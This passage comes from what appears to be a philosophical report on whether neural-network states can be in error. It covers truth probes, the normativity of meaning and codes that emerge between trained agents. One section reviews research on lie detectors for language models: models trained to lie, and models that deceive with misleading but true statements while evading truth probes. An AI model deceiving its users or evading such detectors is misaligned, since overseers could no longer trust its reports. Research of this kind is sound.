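Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the inconsistency lies in the models, not the probes. They trained four kinds of simple probe on affirmative sentences about six topics, then tested them on negated sentences about the same topics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one, and counted anything above 0.5, the result of guessing, as success.

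| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In a control experiment, probes were trained on statements about animals using a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 with the trained weights, so the probes were not creating the distinction between true and false statements by themselves. Probes for the trained model also worked on sentences joined with "and" or "or". These results make it more plausible that capable models have a general state for truth, though a score just above 0.5 would be weak evidence for one.

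Even if Bao and colleagues are right about the weaker models, inconsistency doesn't imply error. If Llama-2-7B has no state that stands for truth in both affirmative and negated sentences, then no such state was wrong about the negated ones. The probe was wrong according to labels that people supplied. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth, so one can't assume that any state had that function. In their test on negated sentences, Levinstein and Herrmann also didn't check whether later layers used the information the probes detected.

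A probe can disagree with its labels because it reads the network's state correctly. Suppose a model has a state that stands for truth, and the state is active for the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A probe that reads the state correctly will classify the claim as true, and researchers will count this as the probe's mistake, although the probe has detected a mistake by the network. To tell this case from one where the probe is bad, researchers need evidence about the state that doesn't come from the labels.

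Tests of lie detectors in 2025 and 2026 show how hard it is to get such evidence. *Did You Lie?* argues that a fair test needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and that most models trained to lie don't qualify. Its researchers trained 13 models to lie whose written reasoning gave evidence that they held the opposite belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. Training might have changed the state that the detectors relied on, or the detectors might never have found a state for truth.

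In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found it hard to improve on asking a model whether its own statements were truthful. Asking gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best method, which put the same question to a model they had trained to be honest, reached only 0.88.

A truth probe can also miss deception while classifying truth correctly. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Suppose someone asks whether a car has ever been in a crash, and the model replies that the car's last inspection found no damage. If the reply is true, a truth probe should classify it as true, even if the car crashed last year. Someone who had labelled the probe a "deception detector" would call the same result a failure.

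### Which error belongs to the network

The three standards agree about none of these cases.

| Case | By the researchers' label | By the function from training | By use in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known entity" features active for Karpathy | Wrong as "known answer", right as "known entity" | Wrong if their job is to mark questions the model can answer, right if it is to register familiar names | Wrong, because they suppressed a refusal and the answer was false |
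| "Starts with S" latent silent for "short" | Wrong | Right for the autoencoder, and no function in the language model | No error, because the model still used the letter |
| Truth probes on negated sentences | Wrong | Unknown, because no one has shown that a state had the job of registering truth | Unknown, because the test didn't examine use |

The "known entity" features provide the best support for the view that some errors belong to the network. The interventions show that the model relies on these features, and its training plausibly favours refusing to answer over inventing an answer. Their supposed content also concerns the model itself, and *Do I Know This Entity?* describes directions of this kind as a form of self-knowledge. Whether a model can recall a paper by Karpathy doesn't depend on how anyone labels its states, although people have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

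But the features may track only familiarity. Karpathy's name is moderately familiar and the features were moderately active, so they may have been accurate. The fault would then lie in the later features, which let a moderately familiar name suppress the refusal. In the invented numbers, the strength of 2.5 would be correct, and the model's mistake would be to decline only above 2 instead of above 1.

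Researchers could test this by asking the model several questions about the same person. For example, the model may be able to state Karpathy's profession but not name any of his papers. If the features were equally active for questions about each, they would be tracking how familiar the person is, not whether the model could answer. If they were much weaker for the question about papers, they would be closer to tracking whether it could answer.

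But equal activation wouldn't prove that the content was "familiar name". A beaver's splash can mean "danger" even though beavers often splash at harmless noises, and familiarity could likewise be an unreliable sign that the model can answer. Researchers would also need to compare versions of the model from different stages of training. If the features developed only when training began to penalise invented answers, even a theory like Neander's might count the activation for Karpathy as an error. If they already tracked familiar names and later training only connected them to the refusal, the two kinds of theory would still disagree.

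## Whether these standards are norms

Even if Claude's "known entity" features failed to perform their function when they were active for Karpathy, that doesn't settle whether they *ought* to have stayed inactive. So far, this report has used "intrinsic norm" for any standard of correctness that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Some philosophers reserve "norm" for something that requires or permits, and some of them think nothing has content without norms in this sense. If they are right, and a network can't have obligations, then its states can't be correct or incorrect, whatever its history.

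### From "correct" to "ought"

The usual argument for the strict view starts from words. Paul Boghossian gave the best-known version in 1989, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the normativity of meaning calls the simple argument. For the word "horse", it runs as follows:

1. If "horse" means horse in someone's speech, they apply it correctly to a thing if and only if the thing is a horse.
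2. To call a use of a word correct is to say something about how the speaker ought to use it.
3. So the meaning of "horse" implies something about what the speaker ought to do.

Nearly everyone accepts the first step, but it is hard to say exactly which "ought" is meant to follow.

| Proposed norm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Speakers ought to apply "horse" to a thing if and only if it is a horse | Nobody can apply the word to every horse, and people presumably have no duty to do the impossible |
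| Speakers ought to apply "horse" to a thing only if it is a horse | For a cow, this implies only that they have no duty to say "horse", not that they have a duty to avoid saying it |
| Speakers may apply "horse" to a thing if and only if it is a horse | Sometimes people ought to say something false |

Daniel Whiting defends the version with "may". Liebesman, in *The Normativity of Meaning*, illustrates the difficulty by imagining a villain who will commit genocide unless someone calls a cat a dog. Whiting can reply that the norm still applies but a more important duty overrides it. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that mere desires can't cancel a real duty, yet she sees no duty to break when neither the speaker nor the listener cares whether a remark is true.

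Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the second step of the argument. They hold that "correct" only sorts uses of a word into two groups, such as true and false. "In tune" seems to work the same way. A guitar's A string is in tune at 110 hertz and out of tune at 104, but whether a guitarist ought to tighten it depends on what she wants, such as to play with a pianist or to keep the lower sound. Hattiangadi compares meaning with the weather. Rain may be part of the reason someone ought to carry an umbrella, but the rest is that the person wants to stay dry, so a theory of rain doesn't have to explain why they ought to carry one.

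Whiting replies that if Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet, and then correctly applied "red" to a red object, it seems to follow that she behaved correctly twice. So "correctly" should mean the same thing in both cases. Liebesman describes how one could resist this argument by treating correctness as a general property with both normative and non-normative forms. For example, old-fashioned grammarians consider it incorrect to end a sentence with a preposition, and one can report their standard without thinking that anyone ought to follow it.

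Both sides agree about which uses of a word are correct, so normativists still have to show that a theory of meaning needs more than a division of uses into correct and incorrect. Likewise, if the content of the horse direction is "horse", its activation for the night-time cow is inaccurate whether or not inaccuracy implies an "ought". Hattiangadi's reply therefore allows that networks can make errors, and it removes one reason to think that error requires obligations.

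The simple argument is also hard to transfer from words to activations, because no speaker applies the horse direction to a photograph. Boghossian extends it to thoughts by appealing to a norm of belief, that one ought to believe something only if it is true. Glüer and Wikforss reply that this norm can't guide anyone, because people must form a view on whether something is true before they can apply the norm, which then supports whatever view they have formed. Even if beliefs have such a norm, an activation of strength 4 along a direction isn't obviously a belief.

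### Norms that follow from content and norms that fix it

Glüer and Wikforss distinguish two ways norms and content could be related. A norm might follow from content, so that a state ought to occur only with horses because it means "horse". Or a norm might determine content, so that the state means "horse" because it ought to occur only with horses.

A norm that follows from content can't help with the disjunction problem, because applying it to the horse direction requires already knowing whether the direction means "horse" or "horse or dim cow". A norm that fixes content could settle which it means, if something other than the content makes the norm apply.

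The idea that norms fix content faces a dilemma that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. If the rule "be active only for horses" fixes the direction's content by guiding the network, the network needs a state that represents the rule, and fixing that state's content would start another regress. If nothing in the network represents the rule, it is hard to say how a network that follows the rule differs from one whose direction just happens to be active mostly for horses, so the rule seems to explain nothing.

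But a rule can apply to people without guiding them. A hockey player who deliberately spears an opponent breaks a rule that isn't guiding them at that moment, although they accepted it by playing. A country's laws apply even to citizens who never accepted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that norms fix the content of thought may be viable only if the norms apply regardless of the thinker's attitudes. An activation has no attitudes, so a norm could apply to it only in this way.

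### Norms that guide no one

A broken mousetrap and a plastic spoon are both bad at catching mice, but only the mousetrap is defective, because catching mice isn't the spoon's job. Jarvis (2012), in *Norms of Intentionality*, uses this example to distinguish whether a thing meets a standard from whether the standard applies to it. He thinks that having a job consists in having certain standards apply to it.

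On this view, a mousetrap ought to catch mice, but only in a limited sense. The "ought" doesn't imply that catching mice is good, since a torture machine also works as it ought when it tortures someone. It doesn't guide the trap, because a trap can't follow instructions. And it still applies to a broken trap that can't catch mice, because only agents are exempt from having to do the impossible.

Jarvis applies the idea to representation with an example. Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing parts of the city. By coincidence the two drawings are exactly alike, and both differ from the present city in some places. Joe's map is wrong about those places but José's plan isn't, because a map should match the city, whereas the city should come to match the plan. Jarvis thinks that mental states get their content in a similar way, from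 what they ought to match.

This gives Jarvis a reply to the claim that correctness only sorts representations into correct and incorrect, without implying a norm. Fred Dretske argued that an arrow on a sign either points to Chicago or doesn't, and that nothing about this is normative. Jarvis answers that a line through the arrow might lead to both Chicago and Milwaukee, so whether the sign represents the direction of Chicago depends on what the sign is for. The horse direction raises the same difficulty, since its activation in response to a dim cow is incorrect if it represents "horse" but correct if it represents "horse or dim cow".

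Jarvis is right that sorting alone isn't enough, but the missing element needn't be an "ought". It could be the intentions of the people who put up the sign or, for a state that nobody designed, a history of selection or training. In Jarvis's own example of such a history, a society uses a substance to purify itself before its gods, and the practice persists because the substance kills bacteria and so reduces disease. He thinks killing bacteria may well be the substance's job, although nobody intends it.

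A state that nothing can guide can therefore have a functional norm, as a heart does, but not a prescriptive one, since a prescription requires someone who could act on it. Calling the functional norm an "ought", as Jarvis does, doesn't change which activations are errors. Liebesman suggests deciding whether something is genuinely normative by the role normativity is supposed to play in the argument. For networks, that role is to separate accurate from inaccurate activations without an interpreter, and a function could do this if it is specific enough.

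### Norms that need other people

Robert Brandom thinks that norms of meaning exist because people treat what others say as correct or incorrect. On his account, someone who says "That's a horse" takes on a commitment, and listeners can ask for reasons and hold the speaker to what follows from the claim, such as that the thing is an animal. Listeners may decide that a speaker who saw the animal only from far away in the dark wasn't entitled to the claim. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, because each participant keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to.

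A whole community could wrongly treat cows seen in dim light as horses, so Brandom can't equate correctness with whatever people accept. He explains correctness by what they would be correct to accept, which makes his account "norms all the way down". Hattiangadi and Gideon Rosen question whether this can explain how a practice creates norms, since the explanation always relies on a further norm. That is a serious limitation for explaining where a network's standards could come from.

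John Haugeland put more weight on commitment to standards, and once complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. In his account, chess players move the pieces legally and also insist on legality. If two pieces turned up on the same square, they would refuse to continue until they had found out what went wrong. He thought that representing things objectively requires a similar readiness to insist on standards and to revise something when results conflict with them.

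A solitary animal is a difficult case for both philosophers. Suppose a squirrel that lives alone buries nuts under an oak. Later it digs under a beech, finds nothing and tries the oak. No other squirrel has corrected it, and it isn't committed to any standard of accuracy. It still seems to have been wrong about where the nuts were, and that error explains why it dug under the beech. Brandom and Haugeland could reply that the squirrel doesn't judge or assert anything in their demanding sense. But then their conditions are for judgement, and an animal's state may be inaccurate without meeting them.

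The animal classifier doesn't meet these conditions either. During training, a program penalises its wrong labels, much as a teacher corrects a pupil. But the classifier can't ask for reasons or object that the teacher's label is wrong. Even the barn system, which withdraws the label "horse" when the lamp reveals no mane, doesn't insist on a standard. If engineers raised the gap it tolerates from 1 to 3, it would keep that label for the cow without objecting. So the classifier lacks norms in Brandom's and Haugeland's sense. The squirrel lacks them too, but it can still misrepresent where its nuts are.

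### Language models and public language

Language models have a better claim to take part in a practice, since they exchange sentences with people. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom to argue that they nevertheless remain outside it, for three reasons:

- Only people determine whether an output is correct.
- Only people are accountable for what happens when someone relies on it.
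- An output counts as a move in a conversation only if people take it up.

Claude gave a false answer when it named a paper that Karpathy didn't write, but on Fenoglio's view this wasn't Claude's mistake, because Claude hadn't committed itself to anything. Greater ability wouldn't change this, because a participant must have a position among others who can challenge and sanction it, and no test of a model's behaviour could show that it has one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

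This is plausible as an account of responsibility, since a company can't escape blame for a false report because a model wrote it. But Fenoglio also concludes that the model contains nothing that could fail to match reality, because it has no commitments. That follows only if content requires commitment, and the squirrel example gives reason to doubt that it does. Fenoglio also holds that an internal model of the world gets its significance entirely from human interpretation. But the "known entity" features affected Claude's answer about Karpathy however anyone interpreted them. This effect alone doesn't give the features content, but it can be used in theories of function to explain how they might have it.

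Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are more willing to attribute content to AI systems. They are externalists, who think what a sign means depends partly on facts outside its user. Tyler Burge defended a social version of this view for people. In his view, someone who thinks "arcane" means "ancient" can still use the word with its public meaning, and even have thoughts about what is arcane, if they accept the community's use as the standard. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing externalist theories are too centred on human beings and propose to adapt them to AI.

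Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network with ten layers of 128 neurons. It gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it to bring its scores closer to those of human assessors. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that the network's output is about credit risk because of this causal history. If so, the number can have a public meaning even though SmartCredit can't be held to account for it.

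Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what the first number in its output, 13,483, means. The bank says it means nothing by itself. The bank may be wrong, but the public meaning of the final score doesn't show that it is. Suppose two networks' scores match for every applicant. One network has a neuron that is active only for people with missed payments, while the other spreads this information over hundreds of neurons. The same public standard applies to both networks' scores, so that standard can't determine the contents of their different internal states.

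A public standard for a model's words also doesn't show which internal state was wrong. When a quirk in a later layer turned an active horse direction into the label "barn", the label was wrong even though the direction was accurate. Moreover, English speakers teach one another when to say "horse", but they have no practice of teaching or correcting directions. Researchers do discuss when a direction misfires, but they share a standard only for the name they gave it.

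Burge's account allows public words to affect the content of private thoughts, but it relies on the person's commitment to the community's use. A direction has no such commitment, so the account does not close this gap. Public language could still help give a direction its function through training, but the resulting standard could differ from the word's standard. For example, the direction's function might be to mark animals that people tend to call horses.

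### Codes that agents develop together

If norms require a community, networks might form one of their own. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small networks, called agents, to communicate without any human language. They were studying how agents come to refer to themselves, but the experiment also shows how a shared code can arise.

Each agent sees a private number (0, 1 or 2) at the start of a ten-step game. At every step it chooses one action that depends on its own number and another that depends on its partner's. It can also send one of six tokens or stay silent. Wu and Xiao rewarded the agents for choosing both actions correctly, but never specified which token should stand for which number.

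With communication, agents chose the right action for their partner's number 91% of the time, compared with 33% without it, which is no better than guessing. No two of the ten pairs developed the same code. A token from an agent's own partner raised the probability the agent assigned to the right number from 33% to 80%. When Wu and Xiao tested 90 combinations of senders and receivers from different pairs, the average gain from communication was only 0.1 percentage points, and performance got worse in 51 of the combinations.

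Suppose token 4 stands for the number 2 for one pair of agents and for 0 for another. If a sender from the first pair uses it with a receiver from the second, the receiver will act on the wrong number, although both agents followed their own pair's code. Within the first pair, sending token 4 for 0 would be an error, and it would mislead the receiver even if no human ever read the exchange. So the tokens have a standard of use that nobody wrote down and that doesn't come from human language.

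Fenoglio holds that conventions among models are norms only if people take them up at some stage. This seems right in the strict sense of "norm", though for a different reason. David Lewis described a convention as an arbitrary regularity that people keep up because it serves a common purpose, and people can do this without being required to conform. The agents' code is a regularity that serves a purpose, but neither agent holds the other to it. Training changed both agents in response to a reward that Wu and Xiao chose.

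The agents do respond to one kind of error. In some versions of the game, each agent received an echo of its last token, but a quarter of the time the researchers replaced the echo with a random token. Speaking carried a small penalty, so agents often stayed silent. Wu and Xiao measured how much more likely an agent was to speak when they changed the echo to differ from the token it had sent.

| What the agent received during training | Change in its chance of speaking |
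|---|---|
| Its own last token | +23 percentage points |
| Its own token from a different game | About 0 |
| Both agents' tokens, in random order and without labels | +24 percentage points |

Agents trained with unlabelled tokens responded much less to a change in their partner's token, by 7 percentage points, so they had learned to tell which token was their own. A probe on an agent's activations always identified the token the agent had chosen, but it identified the token left after random replacement only 75% of the time. The agents therefore seem to compare the echo with what they chose to send. The messages they sent after a mismatch helped their partners, especially early in the game.

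This comparison detects garbled messages but not misuse of the code. If an agent stored its number as 2 when it was 0, it would send the wrong token, receive an accurate echo and have no mismatch to respond to. Like Wittgenstein's diarist, it would have no independent check on whether it had chosen the right sign. It would also receive an accurate echo if a partner from another pair took the token to mean a different number.

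The early and later layers of a single network resemble such a pair. Training adjusts them together in the animal classifier, so the later layers come to respond to the directions the early layers produce. If engineers joined the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of a separately trained one, the labels would probably make little sense. The horse direction can therefore have a use without a community, because that use depends on how two parts of a network fit together.

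But the disjunction problem arises for shared codes too. Suppose a sender uses token 4 for the number 2, and also for 0 at the fifth step. The token might mean "2", in which case the sender regularly makes a mistake, or it might mean "2, or 0 at the fifth step", in which case it doesn't. If the receiver always acts as though the number were 2, the pair loses part of its reward whenever the sender uses the token for 0. That favours the first reading, but because of the reward used in training, not because the agents treat the token as wrong.
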